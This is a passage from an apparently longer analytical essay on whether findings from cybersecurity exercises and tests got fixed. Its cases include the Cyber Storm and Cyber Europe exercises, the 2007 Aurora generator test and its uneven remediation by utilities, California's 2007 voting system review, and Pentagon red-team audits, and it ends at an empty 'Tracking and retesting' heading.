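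DHS did find that the procedures for responding to an attack had become much more mature. The first exercise had exposed problems in sharing information across borders, and the computer emergency teams of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States had since obtained a shared online tool, which they used successfully in the second. Participants also generally told GAO that media relations had gone well, even though DHS had completed only one of its five activities on public communication. The tally was therefore a poor guide to performance in this case too.

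Many of the old problems returned. Companies still did not understand what the federal coordination group did or what happened when officials activated it. One company did not know how to contact US-CERT, and others did not hear that US-CERT had raised its alert level. Even those who heard might not have known what the change meant, because US-CERT, DHS, the information technology industry and the Pentagon each had a separate scale, and outsiders could not easily compare them. The Pentagon used INFOCON, which Eligible Receiver 97 had helped to bring about.

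Handling classified information caused trouble again. After the first exercise, players had asked for a way to remove secret details from a warning so more people could see it. Two years later, a company representative told GAO that it was unclear how information became classified or what companies were allowed to see. A federal official said it was difficult to extract unclassified facts from classified computer systems. Participants found one government web portal too open for secure communication and also too restricted for agencies and companies to share information. They wanted better policies for getting key information to the people responding to an attack, but GAO did not report which facts they had missed.

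GAO interviewed people from only three federal agencies, three industries and a body representing the states, and cautioned against generalising from those interviews. But DHS described much the same confusion over roles in its own report.

In its report, published 16 months after the exercise, DHS called similar findings from one exercise to the next "desirable and to be expected". It argued that the exercise kept growing, that new players joined, and that different causes could produce the same finding. This reasonably explains some of the repetition, since a chemical company in its first exercise may well discover that its contact list is out of date. It is a much less convincing explanation for the confusion about the government's own coordination group, because DHS co-chaired that group and ran both exercises.

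The report also assigned no corrective actions. DHS described it as a foundation for later work. Each organisation assessed its own performance and wrote its own plan, according to *Cyber Storm II* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that now runs the series. This suited an exercise that DHS had promised would be "no-fault", but it left no single public list that an auditor could check the way GAO had checked the 66 activities.

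### The national response plan

The clearest lasting change connected with the series was the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which sets out who does what in a serious attack. Nextgov's *Results of cyber drill will help shape final version of response plan* (2010) reports that findings from the first two exercises influenced the draft. CISA's *Cyber Storm* describes Cyber Storm III, held in September 2010 with 60 companies and 12 foreign partners, as the main test of the plan. A DHS spokesperson said the exercise's results would go into the final version.

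That took six years. Cyber Storm IV, which ran from late 2011 to early 2014, still tested a draft. DHS published the final plan in December 2016, after President Obama ordered it completed in a directive that July. So the exercises helped shape the plan, but they came with no deadline for finishing it.

Cyber Storm III exposed a weakness in the draft that remained unfixed for years. According to Sonecon's *DHS urged to update preparations for multiple cyberattacks*, a subcommittee reviewing the interim plan complained that DHS had still not fixed its system for rating threats. The subcommittee wanted a five-level scale, with utilities and their suppliers handling the least serious attacks and the president possibly declaring an emergency for the worst.

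Participants in the first two Cyber Storm exercises had asked for smaller, more frequent events, partly because "doomsday" scenarios gave agencies little practice with ordinary attacks. Cyber Storm IV consisted of 15 separate exercises, including events for individual states, but Cyber Storm V returned to one large exercise in 2016.

### Cyber Storm IX

In April 2024, more than 2,200 people took part in the ninth edition, which concentrated on food and agriculture. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports several problems that players would have recognised 18 years earlier:

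| Problem | 2006 | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to contact | Players without existing relationships did not know whom to call | One company did not know how to reach US-CERT | Many participants had trouble finding contacts outside their organisation |
| What federal bodies do | US-CERT's role needed clarification | Companies did not know what activating the coordination group meant | Participants did not know what would follow when officials formed a coordination group |
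| Secret or sensitive information | Players needed a way to remove classified details | Companies did not know what they could see | Company and state staff with security clearances complained that federal agencies withheld information |
| How serious an attack is | Officials needed a better way to raise alert levels | Outsiders could not compare the different scales | CISA and its partner agencies rated the attack "High", but a White House-led group thought "Severe" more realistic |

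Secrecy was a recurring problem even though much of the material was not secret. Federal officials and intelligence staff agreed with the other players that they had spent too long debating how widely to share information, much of which came from public sources or private companies. When industry centres passed a member's information to the government, officials sometimes asked them not to share it with their other members. CISA also cited a 2023 GAO review in which 13 of 21 organisations named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a challenge.

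Some problems in the table had changed since 2006. By 2024, officials had a published plan and a standard scoring system, but they disagreed about how to apply the scoring system. The coordination group in the 2024 row was a different body, which officials form for a particular incident under a 2016 presidential directive. Time ran out before players could see this group fully at work, so the exercise did not fully test the part of the plan that many of them found hardest to understand.

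Staff shortages also limited the test. Some agencies could not spare people to help score the attack, and CISA warned that the same might happen in a real crisis. Players who reported an incident received no follow-up, which gave them little reason to report the next one.

CISA followed each finding with recommendations from participants. These mostly addressed broad groups, such as "organizations" or "the federal government", and did not set deadlines. One was for the lead agencies to review their roles under the national plan, which the White House had told CISA in 2023 to update. By September 2024, a new draft was nearly ready for public comment.

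The tenth Cyber Storm exercise was due in autumn 2026 with about 2,000 participants, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*.

### Cyber Europe

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began a similar series, Cyber Europe, in 2010. In the first exercise, on 4 November, public bodies from 22 countries responded to more than 320 scripted events during a simulated failure of internet connections between their countries. Like Cyber Storm, the exercise tested communication and did not touch live networks.

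The exercise produced familiar lessons about countries handling incidents differently and officials having trouble finding one another. ENISA reported that 55 per cent of the countries were not confident they could quickly identify the right contact in a real crisis, even with the directories available. This figure is more useful than a general finding about poor communication because organisers can ask the same question after the next exercise. However, it measures confidence rather than how long officials took to reach the right person.

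The first European exercise included no private companies, though they run most of the networks that would be attacked. ENISA recommended including them, and banks and internet providers joined the 2012 exercise. European governments also worked with ENISA on common procedures for handling a cyber crisis, and tested drafts in that exercise. As in the United States, the most visible result was an agreed way of working together. ENISA could not make national governments act on the lessons, just as DHS could not make companies do so.

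### Private findings and a televised crisis

DHS published what went wrong in Cyber Storm but usually did not name the organisation at fault. Two other American exercises took more extreme approaches to publicity.

In May 2005 the CIA held Silent Horizon, a three-day war game in Charlottesville, Virginia. Participants described it to the Associated Press anonymously because the agency had asked them not to disclose details. About 75 people, most of them from the CIA, gathered in conference rooms to respond to an imaginary attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. The attackers were an alliance that included anti-globalisation hackers, much like the attackers in Cyber Storm I nine months later. The CIA kept the findings private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they influenced Cyber Storm or led to any repairs. Secrecy may have encouraged frank discussion, but it did not help the companies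 that would have had to respond to such an attack.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, staged Cyber ShockWave in February 2010, and CNN televised it. Former senior officials played the president's advisers as malicious software spread through smartphones and the telephone and power networks failed. The officials argued about whether the president had the legal power to cut off infected phones. Viewers could judge that question because the relevant laws were public, but they had no way to judge whether an attack could cause so much damage, because the organisers had written the damage into the script.

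Cyber ShockWave was not a government exercise, and its players had no authority to carry out their decisions. The broadcast could draw attention to a gap in the law, but it didn't oblige anyone in government to address it. Cyber Storm, by contrast, took place inside the department responsible for many of the fixes, and its first report gave GAO something to audit.

### Contacts and practice

Defenders of Cyber Storm often argue that its main benefit is the practice rather than the written findings. In 2006, Paller thought the benefit was that "some of the best and brightest in the country got to know each other". In *CISA cyber leader highlights info-sharing takeaways from Cyber Storm exercise* (Livesay, 2024), CISA's Eric Goldstein spoke of relationships, practices and "muscle memories".

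There is some evidence that the exercises have benefits that don't depend on finding new weaknesses. A federal official told GAO that they were invaluable because they let the official's agency update its call lists and practise its response. In 2024, players found it easier to get help from a cloud computing company if they already knew its support staff, and states preferred to deal with people they knew in CISA's regional offices. Companies and officials also learned about each other's procedures during the 18 months of planning for Cyber Storm II.

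The same argument explains why some lessons keep returning. If an exercise is a form of training, new participants can be expected to repeat earlier participants' mistakes, as each new class of medical students does. Cyber Storm always has new participants, because people change jobs and each edition brings in new organisations. CISA chose the food and agriculture sector in 2024 partly because earlier exercises had neglected it.

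But most of the evidence is participants' own opinions, sometimes collected by the agency that runs the exercise. CISA's 2026 announcement quoted a state official who said the exercise had improved their agency's position "tenfold", without explaining how anyone had measured this. The organisers could test the claim by timing how long players take to reach the right person, and timing the same organisations again two years later. They could also compare newcomers with organisations that have taken part before.

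Practice also cannot change the rules or add staff. A company's security manager may know whom to call at CISA, but the person who answers still needs permission to share a classified warning. Knowing each other does not settle which agency leads the response or give an understaffed agency more people. Players have reported such problems since 2006.

On the public record, the government partly acted on Cyber Storm's lessons. DHS completed all 66 activities from the first exercise, improved its procedures and eventually published a national plan. But eighteen years after that exercise, participants were still asking what the government would do once they reported an attack, and what it was allowed to tell them.

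## 2007: the Aurora generator test and California's voting machine review

The planners of Cyber Storm decided in advance which attacks would succeed, but in two American government tests in 2007, researchers examined real machines. A team at Idaho National Laboratory, working for DHS, wrecked an electricity generator by misusing its controls, and DHS restricted the details. Computer scientists working for California looked for weaknesses in the state's voting machines and published most of what they found.

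California restricted the machines one week after the first reports came out. Eighteen months after the generator test, most of the power companies that federal staff had interviewed were still not following the recommended precautions.

### One damaged generator

A generator that feeds a power grid has to turn in step with it. If a circuit breaker disconnects the generator, the two can drift out of step. If the breaker then closes before they are back in step, the grid abruptly forces the generator's heavy spinning parts into line. In the Idaho test, code-named Aurora, researchers repeatedly closed the breaker out of step until the mechanical stress damaged the machine, according to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

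Engineers already understood this hazard. Francis (2011), in *NERC Aurora Alert Update*, told a transmission company's customers that utilities had known for years that "bad things can happen" when equipment rejoins the grid out of step. The new risk was that somebody could cause the damage through a computer. At an October 2007 hearing, Greg Garcia, the DHS official responsible for cybersecurity, said the department had known for some time that industrial control systems had weaknesses, but this one allowed a cyberattack to do physical harm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *To Secure the Electric Grid*, 2009).

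The test settled only whether someone who already controlled the breaker could destroy the generator. It did not show how many utilities had breakers that an outsider could reach, how hard it would be to break in, or whether losing a few generators would black out a region. Politicians sometimes went further, as when Dingell (2008), in *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*, warned that such an attack could impair the supply of electricity across North America for weeks or months. At the same hearing, Representative Fred Upton was still asking whether there was "an actual threat capable of causing catastrophic damage".

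Even so, this was better evidence than the simulated attacks on power companies in Eligible Receiver 97. In Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*, Joe Weiss, an engineer who advises companies on control systems, says that a group of industry experts wrote the plan for the Idaho test, installed the generator as a utility would have, and checked the results.

DHS began warning people before the demonstration. Nextgov's *Hill* (2008) dates the video of the test to March 2007, but the department had approached the nuclear industry in February, and Representative Michael McCaul recalled a closed briefing in January. The researchers had already worked out that the attack should be possible, and the test gave officials something to show people who doubted it.

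### A restricted warning

DHS marked the details "For Official Use Only" instead of classifying them. Tim Roxey, a nuclear company official who led the private sector's work on Aurora, explained to the House subcommittee that classification would have made it difficult or impossible for private companies to act quickly. Those companies owned about 85 per cent of the country's critical infrastructure.

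Between March and June, teams from the nuclear and electricity industries wrote instructions with help from DHS and the Idaho researchers. The nuclear industry sent out its version on 20 June, and the next day the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-run body that writes reliability rules for the grid, sent an advisory to electricity companies. It asked them to tighten remote access to the devices that protect their equipment, train the staff who used those devices, and guard information about how to reach the devices. Companies had up to 180 days for these steps and longer for others. The advisory also asked them to prepare emergency measures, but to use them only if somebody began exploiting the weakness.

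NERC did not have a complete list of the companies it needed to warn, so it relied on trade associations to pass the advisory on. Representative Rick Boucher later said that the advisory went to 1,800 owners and operators. But NERC's president, Richard Sergel, testified that NERC compiled its list of 1,800 only after the advisory went out. His testimony is in the record of the House Committee on Homeland Security's May 2008 hearing, *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008).

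The nuclear industry moved quickly. It had only 65 sites and a single trade association, and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, asked every plant to report its progress after 60 and 180 days. Plant representatives met weekly with a team that included the Idaho researchers. Roxey testified that by 20 September the problem had been dealt with completely at the plants and in the grid equipment next to them. This was the industry's own claim, and it probably covered only the first set of measures, since Roxey's written statement refers to the nuclear sector's "60 day mitigation".

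Shortly before the October hearing, CNN reported on the test and showed video of the damaged generator. According to SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*, the video was leaked, and the subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, also complained of "press leaks". EPRI, however, writes that DHS officials released it. Many of the engineers responsible for preventing such an attack still lacked the technical details when the public learned that one could wreck a generator.

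### Counting the repairs

Over the following year, Congress heard several very different accounts of how much the industry had done.

| When reported | Who counted | Result | How they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Nuclear industry | 100% of nuclear plants | Weekly reports from the plants |
| October 2007 | NERC | About 75% of the transmission grid | Telephone calls and meetings. Work in progress counted |
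| May 2008 | NERC | 94% of applicable short- and mid-term measures | Written survey. 60% complete and 34% in progress |
| September 2008 | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 23 of 30 utilities not in compliance | Interviews lasting six to eight hours |

NERC's first figure caused a scandal. Representative Bill Pascrell recalled that David Whiteley, a NERC vice-president, had assured the subcommittee at an October hearing that these were "hard numbers". NERC sent out its survey only two days after that hearing. It then told the committee that the information came from a September meeting in St Louis. The committee wrote to the attendees, and none of the nearly 20 who replied reported discussing the repairs with NERC. Pascrell proposed holding the organisation in contempt, and Sergel apologised that it had not been clear.

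The survey was better, but companies could describe each measure only as "complete", "in progress" or "not performing". NERC counted the first two as compliance, even though a company with a ten-year plan could truthfully have answered "in progress". It therefore reported 98 per cent compliance for staff training, although only 28 of the 64 respondents to whom the measure applied had finished it. The overall figure of 94 per cent was a share of the measures, not of the companies. It covered 133 companies and other bodies and left out the long-term measures.

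In October 2007, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the grid, proposed a compulsory survey of which facilities each company was protecting, how, and by when. Trade associations representing most of the companies objected that FERC might not be able to keep the answers confidential. To avoid further delay, FERC set the plan aside and asked a sample of companies to talk to its staff voluntarily, and all of them agreed.

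By September 2008, FERC's staff had interviewed 30 utilities. Almost all had made some progress, but Kelliher (2008), FERC's chairman, concluded in *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats* that "in large part, the Aurora threat remains". In the record of the same hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cybersecurity Threats* (2008), Boucher reported that 23 of the 30 utilities were not complying with the advisory. One had a ten-year schedule for measures due within 180 days, and another had never changed the factory-set user names and passwords on its computers.

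Dingell gave an even lower figure, saying that only two or three of the 30 companies had adequately dealt with the weakness. Both counts could be right if a few companies had followed the advisory without fully removing the danger. In that case, both the advice and the companies would have failed, but no public breakdown shows whether this happened. Sergel had already conceded in May that FERC's review was the most comprehensive and the best information available.

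### Why the utilities were slow

Secrecy was part of the problem. Every utility that FERC interviewed asked for more information about the attack and how to prevent it. Companies had applied the advice differently because they had interpreted the threat in their own ways. Langevin criticised DHS for not providing more technical detail to support its test. The nuclear plants had also received restricted guidance, but they acted within three months. They could question the researchers every week, so the restriction hindered them much less.

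Some companies also doubted the threat. Roxey testified that after 16 months of research, some messages still described the weakness as insignificant because it was hard to exploit, while others called it serious. Weiss wrote that some people denied the damage was possible even after the test. Others had reason to think they were safe. NERC said 25 to 30 per cent of the organisations it surveyed did not have the weakness, because of how they had installed their protective equipment.

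There is less direct evidence about cost. NERC said that companies had to weigh Aurora against other weaknesses, routine maintenance, storm damage and building new facilities. A utility with a ten-year schedule may have planned to wait until its equipment wore out. Some also worried that the fixes would make the power supply less reliable. In Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*, Weiss reports that the Defense Department supported two utilities in installing protective hardware to show that it would not reduce reliability. Cost does little to explain the failure to change a factory password, however.

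The best explanation for the long delay is that nobody could order the utilities to act on the advisory. FERC could enforce reliability standards with fines of up to $1 million a day, but it could not write them. NERC had to draft each standard in public and win two-thirds of a weighted industry vote. FERC could then only approve the result or send it back. The first set of cybersecurity standards had taken about three years to develop. NERC submitted them in August 2006, before the Aurora test, and utilities did not have to comply fully until 2010.

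Kelliher told Congress that FERC had to choose between a quick, voluntary advisory and a slow, compulsory standard. An emergency procedure might produce a standard in 60 days, but it was also public. Sergel said NERC could act quickly, but not "quickly and confidentially simultaneously". Making the repairs compulsory therefore meant publicising the weakness before anyone had to fix it.

Roxey drew the opposite lesson from the nuclear plants, arguing that their success showed the value of voluntary cooperation. Their regulator had only requested reports, not issued a new rule, but a request from a regulator with strong powers is different from a request from a body that admits it can't enforce its advice. FERC's head of electric reliability, Joseph McClelland, later testified that only compulsion would ensure compliance, according to Defense Daily. The one utility executive at that hearing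 disputed his account of how companies had responded.

More than three years after the first advisory, NERC issued a stronger alert, which Power Magazine describes as a recommendation. SC Magazine overstated the change when it reported that NERC was "requiring" companies to protect themselves. Companies had to report their progress by 13 December and every six months until they finished, but the technical remedies were options for them to develop and test. Under NERC's rules, companies had to respond to a recommendation, but NERC could not fine them for failing to carry it out. The regular reports were still an improvement on a single survey, because they made it harder for a company to leave the work "in progress" indefinitely.

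Aurora belongs under "partly acted on". The nuclear plants promptly took at least the first set of measures, but most of the other utilities in FERC's sample did not, and the test did not lead to a mandatory repair.

### The wrong Aurora

The details were still marked "For Official Use Only" in March 2012, so Weiss declined to discuss them in Control Global's *What is Aurora and why is it a risk to grid reliability*.

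In May 2014 the staff of MuckRock, a website that files requests for government records, asked DHS for documents on Operation Aurora, a series of attacks on Google and other companies in 2009. DHS instead sent hundreds of pages about the unrelated Idaho generator test, Threatpost reported. The correspondence is on MuckRock's *Operation Aurora* page. SecurityWeek's *DHS Mistakenly Releases 840-pages of Critical Infrastructure Documents Via Mishandled FOIA Request* warned that some of the pages contained sensitive information and identified potentially vulnerable sites.

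In Control Global's *Aurora and DHS*, Weiss judged that nearly all of the documents were of little interest, but that several pages were not harmless. This suggests that DHS could have released most of the file much earlier and protected the rest. Instead, it released both kinds of material at once because of confusion over a name. This happened seven years after the advisory, which had given utilities until the end of 2007 to complete the more urgent measures.

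### California's review

Debra Bowen was elected California's Secretary of State, the official in charge of its elections, in 2006 after promising to re-examine voting systems the state had already approved. In March 2007 her office published draft criteria for a "top-to-bottom review" and received more than 125 comments. Some people feared the state would invent new standards that vendors could not meet before the February 2008 presidential primary. According to Government Technology's *California Unveils Details On Top to Bottom Review*, Bowen answered that the final plan would test whether the systems complied with existing state and federal law.

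The University of California ran the review under contract, with the computer scientists David Wagner and Matt Bishop as its principal investigators. The California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007) divides the work into four parts. Separate teams examined each vendor's system, except that a single report on accessibility covered them all:

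- Document teams of two or three people read the manuals and the reports of earlier official tests.
- Source-code teams of six or seven people read the instructions that programmers had written for the machines.
- Red teams attacked the machines to find weaknesses in their security or accuracy.
- Accessibility reviewers checked whether people with disabilities, or people who needed another language, could vote on them.

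This division made the findings easier to interpret. Someone reading the code can spot a flaw that an attacker might take months to find, and a successful attack shows that a flaw matters in practice. The document teams could see what earlier testers had examined before the state approved the machines.

*Questions persist about California vote system review* (Zambon, 2007) reported missed deadlines and miscommunication less than three weeks before the first results. One vendor, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), did not submit its system in time. On 27 July the university teams released some of their findings, according to Government Technology's *Findings Released in California's Top-to-Bottom Voting System Review*, and Bowen held a public hearing three days later.

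The California Secretary of State published a red-team report, a source-code report and a document report for each of the three systems that the teams had reviewed by then. The contract, the red team's test protocol, the security plans and the reviewers' qualifications were also public. The teams kept details that would help someone repeat an attack in confidential annexes for the state, and Wagner published a statement on how they had protected sensitive information. Outside experts could therefore question the method and the conclusions without being given instructions for attacking the machines.

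GAO used a similar arrangement in May 2008 after auditing the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that served about 8.7 million people. The public report contained 19 recommendations, and a restricted one contained another 73 about specific weaknesses. At the Homeland Security Committee's hearing that month, the company's representative initially mentioned only the 19. Because GAO had disclosed the total, Representative Al Green could ask in public what had happened to the other 73.

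### The orders of 3 August

The university teams found security weaknesses in all the systems they tested, according to Government Technology, though counties could reduce some of the risks with better security and auditing. Bowen announced her decisions late on 3 August 2007.

| System | Decision on 3 August 2007 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Premier (formerly Diebold) | Approval withdrawn, then restored with conditions | Revised conditions on 25 October 2007 |
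| Sequoia | Approval withdrawn, then restored with conditions | Revised conditions on 25 October 2007 and 1 October 2009 |
| Hart InterCivic 6.2.1 | Approval withdrawn, then restored with conditions | Revised conditions on 6 December 2007 |
| ES&S InkaVote Plus, used in Los Angeles County | Approval withdrawn | Red-team and source-code reports on 2 October 2007; conditional approval on 2 January 2008 |

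Certification of an older Hart system, version 6.1, had ended by voluntary withdrawal, as Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, noted.

Friedman reported in *US Elections* that the conditions allowed each polling place only one touch-screen machine, for voters with disabilities, and required officials to count all of those machines' paper records by hand. These conditions limited the number of votes that a faulty or compromised machine could affect and gave officials a way to detect a wrong total, but they did not repair the software.

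Bowen could act quickly because counties could use only voting systems that the state had approved, and as Secretary of State she could withdraw that approval. The law required her to make any changes at least six months before an election, so she could not postpone the decision and still change the rules for the February primary. The *Riverside Press Enterprise*, in an article reproduced on the blog kimalex (2007), reported that she announced her decision minutes after the midnight deadline, while EFF, the digital rights group, reported that she announced it minutes before.

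Many voters already used paper, which helped. Government Technology quoted an estimate that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 8.9 million people who voted in November 2006 had used paper absentee ballots or paper ballots read by a scanner, which leaves roughly 2.2 to 3 million who had voted some other way. But the decisions affected systems in 39 counties, according to Capitol Weekly's *Bowen fulfills promises, leads California*, and many local officials had to reorganise the primary at short notice. Government Technology's *Decertification Dilemma* describes them "scrambling" to work out how to hold the primary.

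Because Bowen changed the rules on the strength of the tests, the California review counts as "acted on directly".

### Testers with too much access

Vendors and county election officials objected that the review was unrealistic. The university teams had the machines in a laboratory, with manuals and source code that the companies kept private. The critics argued that a real attacker would have to obtain these things and also get past locks, seals, poll workers and audits. In their view, the review left out the people and procedures that counties also relied on to protect elections.

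Bishop replied that the red teams had described what an attacker would need to succeed, and had not estimated how likely an attack was. This concedes part of the objection. The findings showed which protections would fail if an attacker gained a certain kind of access. They did not show that anyone had changed a vote, or that an outsider could easily do so on election day.

The findings were still very useful for deciding whether to approve a machine. An election worker, a county technician or a vendor's employee might already have some of the access that the testers had. Source code can leak, and a company cannot easily make it secret again. The testers were also short of time, since less than three months passed between the state's May announcement and the first reports.

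The objection carries more weight when officials choose a remedy. Better seals and supervision may be enough to stop an attack that requires ten minutes alone with a machine, but they may not be enough if one compromised machine can affect many others. Bowen's orders took some account of this by allowing most of the systems back into use under conditions.

Utilities could make the same complaint about Aurora, since the Idaho researchers started with control of the breaker. The California reports at least showed what access each attack required. Most utilities had only a general advisory about Aurora, so they had a harder time judging whether an attacker could gain the same control in their own systems.

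Before the decisions came out, Schneier, a security expert, predicted that vendors would become less cooperative because they had faced no consequences for obstructing the tests. Bowen's withdrawal of approval from ES&S partly addressed this concern. The company's system then went through a separate review and regained approval about five weeks before the primary.

### Publication or legal power

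Legal power seems to explain more of the difference between the two outcomes than publicity does. The ES&S decision is the clearest evidence, because Bowen withdrew approval two months before any red-team report on that system existed. The nuclear plants are further evidence, because they made their first repairs under restricted guidance while a strong regulator asked for progress reports. Most other utilities remained slow to act even after national television showed the generator being destroyed and members of Congress publicly criticised them.

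Publication still mattered in California because it let vendors, counties and voters argue over the evidence before Bowen decided, and it would have made inaction harder to defend. Legal power alone would not have solved the Aurora problem either, because even if FERC had been able to order repairs in 2007, it would still have had to give the utilities the technical details they were asking for.

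Two cases cannot settle the question, because they differed in too many other ways. California dealt with four vendors, had paper ballots as a backup, and had an elected official, Bowen, who had campaigned for the review. The electricity industry had about 1,800 owners, operators and users, and could not shut down the grid while it made repairs. Bowen also had to act by a fixed date to be in time for the primary, whereas nobody could enforce the utilities' 180-day limit.

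## Since 2012: audits of whether military red-team findings were fixed

Utilities could put off the Aurora repairs because nobody had the power to enforce the advisory. Military commanders can order repairs to their own networks, so the armed forces should find it easier to act on what their red teams report. Auditors have checked several times since 2012 and found that units had fixed many weaknesses but kept poor track of the rest. They also found that some red teams got in through flaws that earlier testers had reported.

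### From certification to repair

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) sets out the current rules. The NSA certifies teams that it judges able to imitate an enemy with little risk to live networks. US Cyber Command then accredits them to operate across military networks. Red teams test equipment the Pentagon is still buying, look for weaknesses in networks already in use, and play the enemy in exercises.

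An organisation can book a red team directly, but if the work may overlap with that of Cyber Command's own forces, the request goes through the command. The organisation and the team agree on dates, targets and conditions for stopping. A few "trusted agents" inside the organisation know about the test and help keep people from mistaking it for a real attack.

When the red team finishes, it must give the organisation a detailed account of the weaknesses and how it exploited them. The organisation is then responsible for the findings and must explain how and when it will fix them in a "plan of action and milestones". A security chief at the parent service or agency tracks the findings, and Cyber Command oversees that reporting. The organisation must also lift any blocks on the red team's internet addresses and destroy its notes of those addresses. Otherwise, defenders could pass the next test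 by blocking the testers instead of fixing the flaws.

The Pentagon issued these rules partly to fill gaps that its Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, found in 2020. Many of the same gaps were already visible in 2012.

### Six organisations in 2012

In *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), the DoD Office of Inspector General examined the work of the NSA, Army, Navy and Air Force red teams and followed up 59 weaknesses they had found. The organisations responsible had corrected or reduced 44 of them but not the other 15, about a quarter.

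| Organisation tested | What the red team reported | Weaknesses left | Plan for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | A complete report | At least one | None |
| Biometrics Identity Management Agency | A complete report | At least one of 15 | No dates, and not updated until the auditors visited |
| Army office that owned the biometric system | Covered by the same report | 2 of 3 | Written after the auditors visited |
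| Kansas National Guard headquarters | A briefing, with no written report | 5 of 10 | None |
| 377th Air Base Wing, New Mexico | 14 of its 28 findings | At least one | No dates |
| USS *Enterprise* strike group | Findings with generic recommendations | Unknown | None |

Fixing three-quarters of the weaknesses is a respectable result, although six organisations are too few to represent the whole military. But every organisation whose repairs the auditors could check had left at least one repair undone. The *Enterprise* was the only one whose repairs nobody could check. The Navy red team tried to retest the ship remotely while it was at sea, but failed because the testers needed to be on board.

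Some weaknesses were not fixed because the right person did not know about them. In Kansas, the Air Force team found diagrams of a secret network on an unclassified shared drive, where anyone with access to the drive could open them. The team briefed the chief information officer but wrote no report, so the head of the communications branch did not know that the diagrams were a problem. At the Army office, the staff responsible for tracking weaknesses had left. Elsewhere, people lacked money, could not work out a solution, or wrongly assumed that a colleague had fixed the problem. The air base gave its staff extra training on hiding their identity badges when they went out, but the rule was hard to enforce.

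The red teams themselves caused part of the problem. The Air Force commander left half of the air base's findings out of the written report, judging them not significant enough, including one about secret information stored on a non-secret network. The Navy team used a template for its recommendations because earlier tests had produced similar findings. This saved time, but if many ships have the same weakness, the useful recommendation is probably to the fleet, about how it trains crews or sets up its networks.

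That recommendation would have been hard to make for the military as a whole, because the teams had not sent any of the six assessments to every headquarters that should have received it. The Army and Air Force teams had promised to keep the results within the organisations they tested, the Navy considered its reports internal, and the NSA team was waiting for approval. Red teams worked by invitation, so a promise of confidentiality may have made commanders more willing to invite them. But it also prevented Strategic Command, which then oversaw this work, from keeping a central file and looking for patterns.

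None of the six organisations could show that it had reported the weaknesses as federal rules required. Officials at several considered the tests internal operations and concluded that they did not need to track the results.

In their replies, the commanders disagreed about what a red team is for. The head of Fleet Cyber Command accepted that reports should recommend a remedy for every weakness, but pointed out that the Navy team's main job was to create effects during exercises. The team saw the network as an attacker would and did not know enough about the whole system to design every repair. Army Cyber Command worried that a standard report format would restrict its methods. The Kansas headquarters said it had fixed three of its five outstanding problems, but that the other two were outside its control because its public affairs staff approved what appeared on official websites and the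 National Guard Bureau controlled its internet traffic. The auditors accepted this answer, which shows that finding the person who could make a repair was still difficult within a military chain of command.

### One repair in twenty

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (October 2018) contains the best-known example of a recurring finding. GAO reviewed tests of selected weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major programmes. In one test, the red team found that the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and used the same weaknesses to take control of the system again. Programme officials told GAO that they had identified a solution, and blamed a contractor error for the failure to put it in place.

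That figure is for a single weapon, and GAO warned that its examples did not apply to every system. But in another test, the team exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified. GAO found that nearly all the major weapons programmes that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could endanger their missions. Two testers got into one system in an hour and had full control within a day. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, which the testers looked up on the internet.

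These tests probably understated the problem. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Another team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon depended on it. But the weapons were still under development, so engineers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

Many programme officials, including some whose systems had never been assessed for cybersecurity, told GAO that their systems were secure, citing the protections they had installed. Others dismissed the tests as unrealistic, saying that the testers had too much information and access. California's election officials had made the same objection in 2007. Test organisations and the NSA replied that a real attacker could spend months or years gathering such information, and that giving it to the testers made up for their lack of time.

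This is a good answer if the attacker is a wealthy foreign state, but a weaker one if the attacker is an amateur. Still, many of the successful attacks needed only basic tools, and an unchanged default password is a weakness whether or not the tester has seen the design documents.

The officials gave better reasons for slow repairs. One programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch could take months. A faulty patch could do far more harm in an aircraft than in an email system. Some weapons in use also had to return to particular places to be patched. These are good reasons for a late repair, but they do not explain the 20 weaknesses, for which the programme already had a solution and did not notice that it had not been put in place.

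### Secrecy inside the Pentagon

According to the officials GAO interviewed, the Pentagon typically classified weaknesses in weapons already in use as Top Secret or higher. This kept the information from enemies, but also from people on the same side:

- One programme's staff could not learn about weaknesses in the other systems to which their weapon was connected.
- Officials who studied weaknesses across many weapons could not tell one programme what they had learned from another.
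- Some operators and network defenders did not have the necessary clearances.
- Some Navy ships had no facilities for receiving or storing highly classified information.

Experts told GAO that designers could repeat a mistake in a new weapon because they did not know it had caused problems in an old one. Secrecy can therefore allow a flaw to recur in later programmes even when the first programme fixes it.

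GAO did not recommend simply declassifying the results. It acknowledged that spies had stolen information from defence contractors and that the Pentagon might favour protecting information because so much was at stake. Separating the general lesson from the particular weapon could reduce the conflict between protecting information and sharing it. For example, a warning that radio receivers of a certain design can let in attackers would help other designers without identifying the aircraft in which testers found the flaw.

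### Tracking and retesting

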